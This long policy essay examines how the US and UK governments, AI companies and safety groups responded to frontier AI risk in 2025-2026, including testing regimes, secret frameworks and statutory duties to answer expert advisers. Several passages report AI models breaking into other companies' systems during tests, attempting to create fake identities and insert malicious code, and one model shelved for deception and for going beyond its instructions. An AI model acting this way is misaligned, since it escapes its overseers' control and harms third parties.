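Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the two versions. The May version let the government have a model for up to 90 days before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30. He also added the commerce secretary to the officials involved.

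The review is voluntary. Trump also directed several departments to set up a clearinghouse where the government, technology companies and infrastructure operators such as hospitals and power companies can find and fix software flaws, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). She attributes the order partly to Mythos. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the order but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026).

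Warner's criticism is partly fair. Both presidents wanted the government to know what new models could do before the public got them. But Biden required developers to report their own test results, whereas Trump asked them to hand over the models. Trump's officials will learn more than Biden's did if every leading developer cooperates, but they will learn nothing about the models of any developer that refuses.

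### What the government stopped publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would go on testing models and sharing results inside the government.

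The *Journal* also described a fight between agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

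Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish as much as possible. He agreed that leading models raised serious security problems, but argued that published tests help American researchers and that CAISI's had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

CAISI has continued to publish some of its work, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research. On 8 July, a month after the reported instruction, it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page document on a new Chinese model. The same month it published a joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST, its parent agency, later listed an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. CAISI has also issued guidance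 on dealing with incidents during the training and testing of AI, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, which is open for public comment until February 2027.

NIST's list includes no assessment devoted to an American model since Trump returned to office. The list may be incomplete, but if it is complete, the gap began well over a year before the June instruction, so worries about Mythos can't fully explain it.

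The selective publication resembles the CDC's handling of vaccine studies, in which the agency published a flu study and blocked a Covid study that used the same method, but it is easier to justify here. Z.ai publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, and an attacker learns little from CAISI's results. American companies usually keep their weights secret and give CAISI access in confidence.

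But these excuses don't fully justify withholding test results for American models. The Biden-era institute published tests of closed American models, and CAISI published a detailed chart of how often Kimi K3 and other models reached each stage of building a working attack on software. If the government can publish that about Kimi K3 without helping criminals, it could probably publish something similar about an American model that is already on sale. American readers now have their government's account of the dangers in Chinese models, but not in the models they are more likely to use.

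American models do appear in these documents for comparison. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That put the best openly available Chinese model about six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking.

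### A framework nobody could read

By 16 June the administration had forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model on security grounds, a step that PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) called unprecedented. Two weeks earlier, Trump had made review voluntary. He and his officials were evidently willing to compel a single company when they thought a danger was immediate.

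Fall resigned in July after about three months as director (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then.

The order required officials to write a framework for the voluntary reviews by early August. They finished on time but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that only the benchmarks and the threshold for choosing which models to review were classified. A White House official told Axios that the government was not obliged to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

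The framework's contents leaked within a day. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people who had attended briefings said that the reviews would cover only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that officials had not clearly defined either term. Models with published weights would be exempt. During a review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would share the work, with no single office in charge.

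The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, complained that secrecy about the framework would keep outsiders from knowing which companies it covered, how officials would judge a model, or who would get early access (Cato Institute, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But around the end of October, the national cyber director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

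### Self-policing

Nolan (2026) reports that by early August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their own models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted time for safety measures to catch up. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, played down the danger.

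Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this with the position of other governments, including China's. On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

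*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump had lunch with the executives the same day and signed an accord with them. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and create a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of turning the promises into law. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort.

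The accord would produce assessments, but each would go to the board of the company it covered. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies were keeping their promises.

In October the White House was planning to move three senior officials from the testing centre to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre was by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". On 8 November two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the administration had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

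Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. Prendergast's theory of yes-men suggests a milder worry, that staff who work for two officials with well-known opinions will start to anticipate those opinions.

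The White House also said that Trump had commissioned a report on the risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

### Five explanations

Observers have offered five main reasons for all this. Each predicts something slightly different, so the record can help to choose between them.

| Explanation | What officials should do if it is right | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
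| Ideology | Resist any warning whose remedy is regulation | Repeal of Biden's order on the first day | Disabling Anthropic's model |
| Industry lobbying | Change policy when companies ask | The order called off on 21 May, and the shorter review | OpenAI's call for a stronger testing centre, and the refusal to slow down |
| Rivalry with China | Reject whatever slows American companies, and publicise Chinese weaknesses | Trump's stated reason on 21 May, and the assessments of Chinese models | Disabling Anthropic's model |
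| National-security secrecy | Hide whatever would help an attacker | The pause in June, and the classified benchmarks | Withholding an unclassified framework |
| Distrust of the forecasters | Ignore warnings from suspect sources until others can check them | Vance's remarks in Paris, and the reaction to Mythos | The refusal to slow down after Musk changed sides |

Ideology explains the administration's actions in 2025 better than those in 2026. In 2025 it removed a rule it had promised to remove and told its testers to look only for demonstrable dangers. A year later it was asking for early access to every leading model. A commitment to deregulation also doesn't easily explain the secret criteria, because they give officials more discretion over companies, and people with that commitment, including those at Cato, are among the strongest critics of the secrecy.

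Any explanation of the record based on lobbying has to specify whose lobbying, because the companies disagreed with each other. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI about a week before the pause, and Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Neither got what they wanted from the government. Trump listened instead to Huang and Sacks, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs AI models, so Huang has an interest in as many models as possible being built.

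The exemption for open models is consistent with Huang's influence. He champions open models and met Trump and Lutnick the week before officials presented the framework, and Nvidia's staff took part in the presentation, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). But an official worried about China could have reached the same policy without him, because an American review can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so including open models would have burdened only the American ones.

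The argument that American companies can't slow down because of competition with China depends on America's lead in AI being small. Trump has weakened it by repeatedly saying that America leads "by a lot", since with a large lead the companies could slow down and stay ahead. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reported in January 2026 that experts put the lead at a few months, although America is far ahead in chips. CAISI, the administration's own AI testers, gave similar figures in July.

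Security is a good reason to hide what a model can do, but a weaker reason to hide the rules on how officials handle it, since a hacker gains little from knowing that reviewers must keep a log. Competition among officials for control is a better explanation here, though the table omits it. In June the work moved from the Commerce Department towards the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber director, and by autumn CAISSI's staff were moving as well. An office that has just won control of AI model reviews has a reason to keep the losing office from publishing, whatever the reports contain. That motive would not be ideological, but it would have the same effect on readers.

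Musk's change of mind is the best test of whether Trump dismissed AI warnings because he distrusted the people giving them. In May Musk opposed even a voluntary review, but by September he wanted safety measures to catch up. A warning from someone who used to resist safety rules should count for more than one from Amodei, who has warned about AI for years. Trump seated Musk beside him at lunch and still promised not to limit the technology. Either he did not believe the warning, even from a friend, or he believed it and thought the downsides of slowing down were too great.

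### The administration's reasons

Trump's officials have mostly defended their decisions by pointing to the downsides of acting, which are a legitimate reason for not acting. In the opening of the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump attributes America's lead to its talent and to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Vance said in May that the government was trying to "balance that safety against innovation".

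Their estimate of how much reviews could reduce America's lead in hacking ability is not absurd either. CAISI's figures put that lead at about four months, or 120 days. A 90-day review would have used up three-quarters of it, the 30-day review that Trump chose a quarter, and the 14-day review that some companies wanted about an eighth. These are upper limits, because a company can work on its next model while officials examine the last one, and officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who once worked for a Democratic-led Senate committee, calls testing a reasonable idea but sees "a real risk" that it could slow developers down.

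The voluntary approach also produced some results. CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI without a law requiring them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft framework. Compulsory rules would have taken longer to write, and companies might have fought them in court.

The administration also changed its policy when the evidence changed, which is consistent with Bayes' theorem. An official who thought in January 2025 that dangerous hacking by AI was some way off should have become more worried after seeing Mythos. To prove that ideology had filtered his judgment, a critic would have to show that he gave the earlier forecasts too little weight at the time, which is harder than showing that they came true.

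In 2025 and 2026, officials publicly described the downsides of caution but never estimated the probability of harm from AI. This omission is the weakest part of their defence, because a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance call for very different policies, and everything Trump and Vance said is compatible with both.

### Forecasts and demonstrations

Mythos seems to have led to a government order within two months, which forecasts had not done in a year. Experts had been predicting since before Trump's return that AI would become good at hacking. The 21 May ceremony fell through, but the order came on 2 June and dealt mainly with the kind of danger that Mythos had made visible.

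But the demonstration is not the only difference between Mythos and the forecasts. The men who carried the warning were the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. It concerned banks, which have money to lose and influence over the government. The remedy was also mild. Looking at several episodes together, we can ask which of these differences matters most:

| Danger | Evidence | Remedy on offer | Response |
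|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, hacking, loss of control (January 2025) | Forecasts | Compulsory reports from developers | Trump abolished the reports |
| Weapons and hacking (July 2025) | Forecasts | Voluntary testing by CAISI | Officials adopted it |
| Hacking (April to June 2026) | Demonstration by Mythos | Voluntary review and help for defenders | Trump signed a weakened version |
| AI agents out of control (summer 2026) | Incidents that companies disclosed | A slowdown | Trump refused it and accepted self-policing |

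In all four rows, officials accepted the voluntary remedies and rejected the restrictive ones, whether or not anybody had demonstrated the danger. A demonstration did lead to stronger voluntary measures, since the 2026 order went further than the 2025 plan, but it did not get Trump to accept a slowdown.

Four episodes are a small sample, and someone else might divide them differently. The companies' incidents were also minor. A break-in during a safety test is much less alarming than a tool that could threaten every bank, so Trump may have been judging the evidence rather than the remedy. The disabling of Anthropic's model in June does not fit the pattern, because it was both restrictive and compulsory. It targeted one company already in dispute with the Pentagon, so it is hard to know how much the danger influenced the decision.

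Waiting for a demonstration is sometimes the right policy. Take the measure from earlier that costs 2 and averts a loss of 100, and an official who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If she acts now, she pays 2. If she waits, she pays nothing when the danger turns out to be imaginary. When it is real, she pays 2 if a harmless demonstration warns her in time and loses 100 if it does not. With w as the chance of a timely warning:

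expected cost of waiting = 0.1 × (2w + 100(1 − w))

If a timely warning is certain, waiting costs 0.2 on average, a tenth of the price of acting. If the chance of a warning is one in two, waiting costs 5.1 and she should act now. The break-even point is a chance of about 82%. If she thought the danger only 3% likely, it would be about 34%. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the measure works as well late as early.)

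For hacking, a high value of w is plausible because software flaws are easy to look for in a test, and attacks on a few companies usually come before attacks on everyone. An official could defend waiting in 2025 on those grounds. But the warning in 2026 still depended on luck, because the company with the first model that could do this chose to hold it back. If the same abilities had first appeared in an open Chinese model, attackers and defenders would have got them on the same day.

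The response was also slow relative to the danger. Bessent met the banks in April, and officials finished the framework about four months later, in early August. CAISI found that the best open Chinese model was four months behind the best model in its comparison at hacking. If that lag held, an open model as capable as Mythos would have arrived at about the time officials finished a framework that exempts open models. One comparison is weak evidence for a forecast, and Mythos may have been a bigger leap than earlier models, but the government had published the figures needed to make this one.

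Loss of control is different because nobody can demonstrate it in full without suffering it. If the first AI system able to escape its operators did so permanently, w would be zero for that danger, and a government that insisted on a demonstration would learn of its mistake too late to correct it. Researchers can still demonstrate parts of the danger by testing whether a model deceives the people checking it, resists being switched off, or breaks out of the computer it is running on. The incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed were accidental demonstrations of one of these parts.

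A partial demonstration of a danger is useful to officials only if they have decided beforehand what it would mean. The CDC in 1976 had not decided what evidence would stop its vaccination programme, and Trump's administration has not stated publicly what evidence would make it start restricting AI. Officials could specify that a model's escape from a secure test environment would trigger a compulsory review of that model. Companies would then know what to expect, and officials who later disliked the review would find it harder to dismiss the escape as minor. The classified threshold in the June order may work this way for hacking, but nobody outside the process can tell. The order's benchmarks measure hacking ability, not whether a model stays under control.

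## Other governments, AI companies and safety organisations

Britain's Labour government has also put off regulating frontier AI, though it did not come to power promising deregulation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers repeated the promise that July. They were still delaying the bill in August 2025, as Kraus notes, although they had already published an AI Opportunities Action Plan. A commitment to growth may have made ministers doubt the danger, or they may have believed the danger was real but thought the bill would cost too much.

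### Britain keeps its testers and delays its law

Ministers who wanted a lower estimate of the danger could have got one from the testing institute, which they were already reshaping. The institute got a new name and a narrower brief that excluded bias and freedom of speech.

But the institute kept working on loss of control, which the American testers' new brief did not mention. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems to their makers' goals. It justified the project with a forecast that "today's methods for training and controlling AI systems are likely insufficient" for future ones. Müller and Spielkamp quote this line with disapproval in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*.

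A year later the institute was still reporting alarming results. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), it documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of their hacking ability. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

The growth agenda does not seem to have lowered the institute's estimate of the most serious dangers, but it may have affected which less serious ones the institute studies. When Republicans call AI safety a cover for left-wing politics, they often have bias and speech in mind, and the *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had held back the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

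If a bill would annoy Washington, ministers can honestly decide to wait until they think the risk is high enough to justify the diplomatic harm. But they can only make that judgement if they have a probability in mind, and no law requires them to state one when their own institute publishes a bad result.

### The G7 returns to optimism

In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". Kraus found that the main concerns in it were strain on power grids and some people missing out on the technology. In 2023 the G7 had asked developers, in a code of conduct, to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves.

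The evidence of danger had not weakened in those two years, and the first International AI Safety Report came out five months before the 2025 statement. That statement was about prosperity, though, so its focus on benefits is unsurprising, and G7 documents from 2016 to 2018 had a similar focus. The leaders were cautious in 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. Their emphasis has followed their mood more closely than any estimate of the risk, both when they became more cautious and when they became more optimistic.

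Kraus attributes much of the change to Trump but notes that France changed its position before Trump returned. France had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In the meantime, the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros to build general-purpose models. Cédric O, a former minister and a Mistral co-founder, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could "kill Mistral".

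General-purpose models had become more powerful over those 18 months, so France had no obvious reason to lower its estimate of the danger. But regulation had become more costly for France, because it now had a company that it could lose. A government may take that loss into account, but a former minister with a stake in the company is poorly placed to estimate it.

NATO has been more open about its threshold for accepting risk, so critics can dispute it. It plans to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepts that "some acquisition and procedural risks need to be an inherent part of innovation".

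Governments can also act alike for different reasons. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Vance complained about excessive regulation, while the British government said the text did not deal adequately with national security.

### Why officials lost interest

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests that the decline may be due to changes of government, more urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition. Any of these could contribute to the decline even if officials believed the forecasts.

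She thinks better arguments will help only up to a point, and campaigners should also look for measures officials want for other reasons. Using AI to develop vaccines might please a minister who cares about growth and also reduce the danger from engineered diseases. Preparing for a cyberattack makes sense whatever a government believes about extinction.

Researchers could use this advice to test for solution aversion by recording ministers' estimates of the danger before and after campaigners changed their proposed remedy.

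One drawback, as the theory of pandering predicts, is that advisers who propose only measures that ministers already like may stop mentioning dangers that need unpopular ones. Whittlestone insists that the overlap between goals be genuine, but a genuine overlap on vaccines still leaves no minister backing work on loss of control. She also recommends having policies ready for an incident that revives official interest, and Mythos had roughly that effect in Washington.

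### Anthropic and a factor of two

AI companies have conflicting commitments. Anthropic sells AI and also warns the public about it, and Sacks accused it of exaggerating the danger to win favourable regulation. If he was right, its published estimates should tend to overstate the risk.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The figure mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

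The evaluator METR read a private version of the same report. The report's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

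This is close to a controlled experiment, because the company, the month and the evidence were the same and only the reader differed. Suppose the private wording meant a 40% chance of being over the line (an invented figure). A regulator who acts when the chance reaches one in three would act on the private version but not on the public one. White House staff had made climate forecasts less alarming by adding uncertainty, while here leaving it out had the same effect.

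METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Several numbers were available to anyone describing the acceleration. The first four rows below compare progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

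| Measure | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) |
| Same index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |
| METR's overall judgement in October 2026 | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | Bot Mutiny |
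| Staff's impression of their own productivity | About 12 times | Brinsa |

The last row measures something different, but it can be consistent with the others. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses a simple model in which research depends equally on people's labour and on computing power for experiments. She estimates that to double the pace of overall progress, AI must speed up the discovery of better methods by two to three times. Because labour is only half of what discovery needs, researchers would have to work four to nine times faster (2² to 3²), and more as the easy discoveries run out.

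Given that range, "not yet" was a defensible best guess. Anthropic rounded a figure near two downwards, the opposite of what we would expect if Sacks's accusation were true. A commercial motive is not obvious either, because investors might welcome faster progress. It is more plausible that Anthropic wanted to stay below its own threshold, or that it was being cautious about a number it thought was probably too high.

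Anthropic also gave METR the private text that exposed the difference, which a company intent on concealment would be unlikely to do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company volunteered some alarming information it did not have to disclose.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. That omission also made the risk look smaller. Two errors are weak evidence of a pattern, since chance alone would make both understate the risk one time in four.

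Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's November findings. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he accepted that AI was accelerating the company's work but found it difficult to put a figure on the effect. He conceded that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. These remarks answer the complaint about secrecy but do not explain the August wording.

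METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could share their main conclusions. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is equally consistent with its safety commitment, under which a recipe for faster AI research is dangerous, and with a commercial interest. Comparing the alarming and the reassuring evidence that Anthropic removed would be useful, but only people inside the process can do it.

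Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

In October, by contrast, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact a different METR review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing.

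By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published on 5 November, and in an amended filing on 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The change could be a response to METR, to better models or to the legal risk of misleading investors. Even so, Anthropic moved from "not yet" to "met" in three months, so it was not refusing to consider the evidence.

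### The model OpenAI did not release

The first of several unwelcome findings for OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to tighten security, and delayed certain larger training runs for longer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key part in the break-in.

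In August OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra did meet the company's critical threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. OpenAI planned a limited release anyway, with stronger safeguards.

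OpenAI then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. On 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive by the company's standards, went beyond what people had asked it to do and did not check back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

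OpenAI cancelled a product launch because of an assessment by its own staff, who had reasons to report what their employers wanted to hear. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the yes-man theory, in which staff always do so. The cancellation is also better evidence of caution than a promise would be.

The test could have been harder, though. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, especially since OpenAI expected the new version to be much better at working without human help. The company could also delay the release more easily because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

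Hacking ability is a harder case, because customers want a model that finds security flaws and the danger falls mostly on other people. OpenAI slowed down, added safeguards and went ahead. Its threshold may be higher for a danger that it thinks it can contain. An outsider can't tell whether that explains the decision or whether OpenAI takes safety warnings more seriously when acting on them is also good for sales.

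The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the cancellation, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Comparing both models' scores on the same alignment tests would help show whether the bar had changed.

Withholding a model also affects forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR's analysis included Anthropic's recent internal models. Outsiders who plot only released models will therefore tend to see slower progress than the companies do. A company can cause this error by being careful about releases, without intending to mislead anyone.

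### The charge against safety organisations

Müller and Spielkamp, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, think that effective altruism and longtermism have too much influence over AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good by calculation, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Müller and Spielkamp say that funders and groups with these commitments treat superintelligence as inevitable and direct attention to extinction and away from people AI is harming now.

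They cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, spent on AI safety. They also cite its fellowship scheme, which placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

These facts are evidence of influence rather than filtering. A foundation that wants to prevent extinction will pay for research on extinction, as a cancer charity pays for research on cancer. The influence also did not decide the result. The four senators' 2024 plan called for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, an unlikely priority for people who expect that innovation to cause human extinction.

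Their mathematical objection is stronger. Longtermists may count the loss from extinction as almost infinite, in which case even a tiny probability of it outweighs every present concern. In the earlier example, raising the loss from 100 to a million lowers the threshold from 2% to 0.0002%.

Because this is a difference of values, it does not by itself bias the forecast, but it does affect how useful the forecast is to the organisation. A group with a threshold of 0.0002% would act on a forecast of either 10% or 0.1%, so it has little use for research that might replace one with the other. It also has to persuade governments, whose thresholds are so much higher that only the 10% forecast would persuade them. An organisation could sincerely believe its own forecast and still pass on only the alarming figure.

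Müller and Spielkamp also object that probabilities of superintelligence are personal judgements, since nobody can observe the event repeatedly as they can a coin toss. But they then call a path from human rights violations through weakened democracy to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which is also a personal judgement. They rightly admit that showing a bias against such complicated paths would take empirical research, but a reader who discounts one forecast because the event is unrepeatable should discount the other too.

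They also suggest that extinction is a convenient worry for companies because it does not threaten profits. But it did threaten them in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled a launch because of deception and disobedience, the faults that researchers worried about loss of control look for. The pause that many of these researchers want would cost the companies far more.

### Reassuring forecasts from worried people

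Safety organisations that ignored reassuring forecasts would be unlikely to fund them. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel's median forecast for AI that outperforms most professionals is 2050. The institute also published the results of its 2022 tournament, in which the median AI specialist estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%.

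METR has published findings that support alarming claims about AI and findings that undercut them. In a 2025 trial, it randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced programmers could use AI on. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. People in the safety community use this result against alarming claims. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in a thread by wunan cited it as a reason to disbelieve reports from Anthropic's staff that AI had doubled their productivity.

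Forecast errors are also informative, because an organisation that favours alarm should usually predict too much progress. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The AI Futures Project overestimated progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026. Three of these four errors were underestimates, but all three concern the same burst of progress, so together they are little more evidence than a single error would be.

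This evidence comes mostly from researchers, but the charge of filtering forecasts fits campaigners better. A group that lobbies for a pause has the motive that Kafka and colleagues studied in their experiments on solution attraction. Its leaflets are unlikely to feature the 0.38% estimate, just as a trade association's leaflets are unlikely to feature the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

A researcher could measure the selection by taking two forecasts of similar quality, one alarming and one reassuring, and counting which of them each safety group passed on to its supporters. Suppose 20 groups each promoted one forecast, and 15 chose the alarming one. If each group were equally likely to choose either, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Since editors also like alarming news, the researcher would need to count which of the two ordinary newspapers reported, and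 then repeat the count with trade associations.

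## Laws that oblige governments to answer expert assessments

The Climate Change Act 2008 obliges the British government to answer its climate advisers in public, but no law requires ministers to respond to an alarming result from their AI testing institute. In the United States, the transportation and energy secretaries each have a similar duty to answer a safety board. In England and Wales, anyone who receives a coroner's warning about preventable deaths must reply in writing.

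Laws that require governments to respond to expert assessments make it harder for officials to accept an assessment and then do nothing, but they can't make officials believe it.

| Who assesses | Who must answer | Deadline | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee (UK) | The energy secretary | 15 October, which ministers can extend | A response to "the points raised" |
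| National Transportation Safety Board (US) | The transportation secretary | 90 days | Adopt all, part or none of it, with a timetable and reasons for any refusal |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (US) | The energy secretary | 45 days, plus up to 45 more | Accept or reject, in whole or part, with planned actions |
| Coroners (England and Wales) | Whoever has the power to act | 56 days, which the coroner can extend | Action with a timetable, or an explanation of why there will be none |

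None of the four laws sets a penalty for failing to answer.

### Britain's climate advisers

The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that reports by 30 June in most years on the UK's progress towards its emissions targets. Under section 37, the energy secretary must put a response before Parliament by 15 October. He can extend the deadline by an order that stands unless Parliament votes it down.

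| Committee's report | Government's reply | Days after 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 October 2019 | 0 |
| 2022 | 30 March 2023 | 166 |
| 2023 | 26 October 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 63 |
| 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 14 |

The four most recent replies in the table were 64 days late on average. Ministers made at least three of them lawful by extending the deadline. In 2024 they moved it to 19 December, according to NQA's *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2024). They had a fair excuse that year, because a general election in July had brought in a new government. But they also extended the deadline in 2023 and 2025, when there was no election.

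The content of the replies is a bigger problem than their timing. The 2019 reply was on time, but the committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, said the government had "a plan for a plan" (Committee on Climate Change, *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report*, 2019). In 2022 the committee asked ministers to legislate for privately rented homes to meet a set energy efficiency standard by 2030. Ministers replied in the UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 recommendations* (2023) that they had consulted on the idea and would publish a summary of the responses, but they did not say whether they would legislate.

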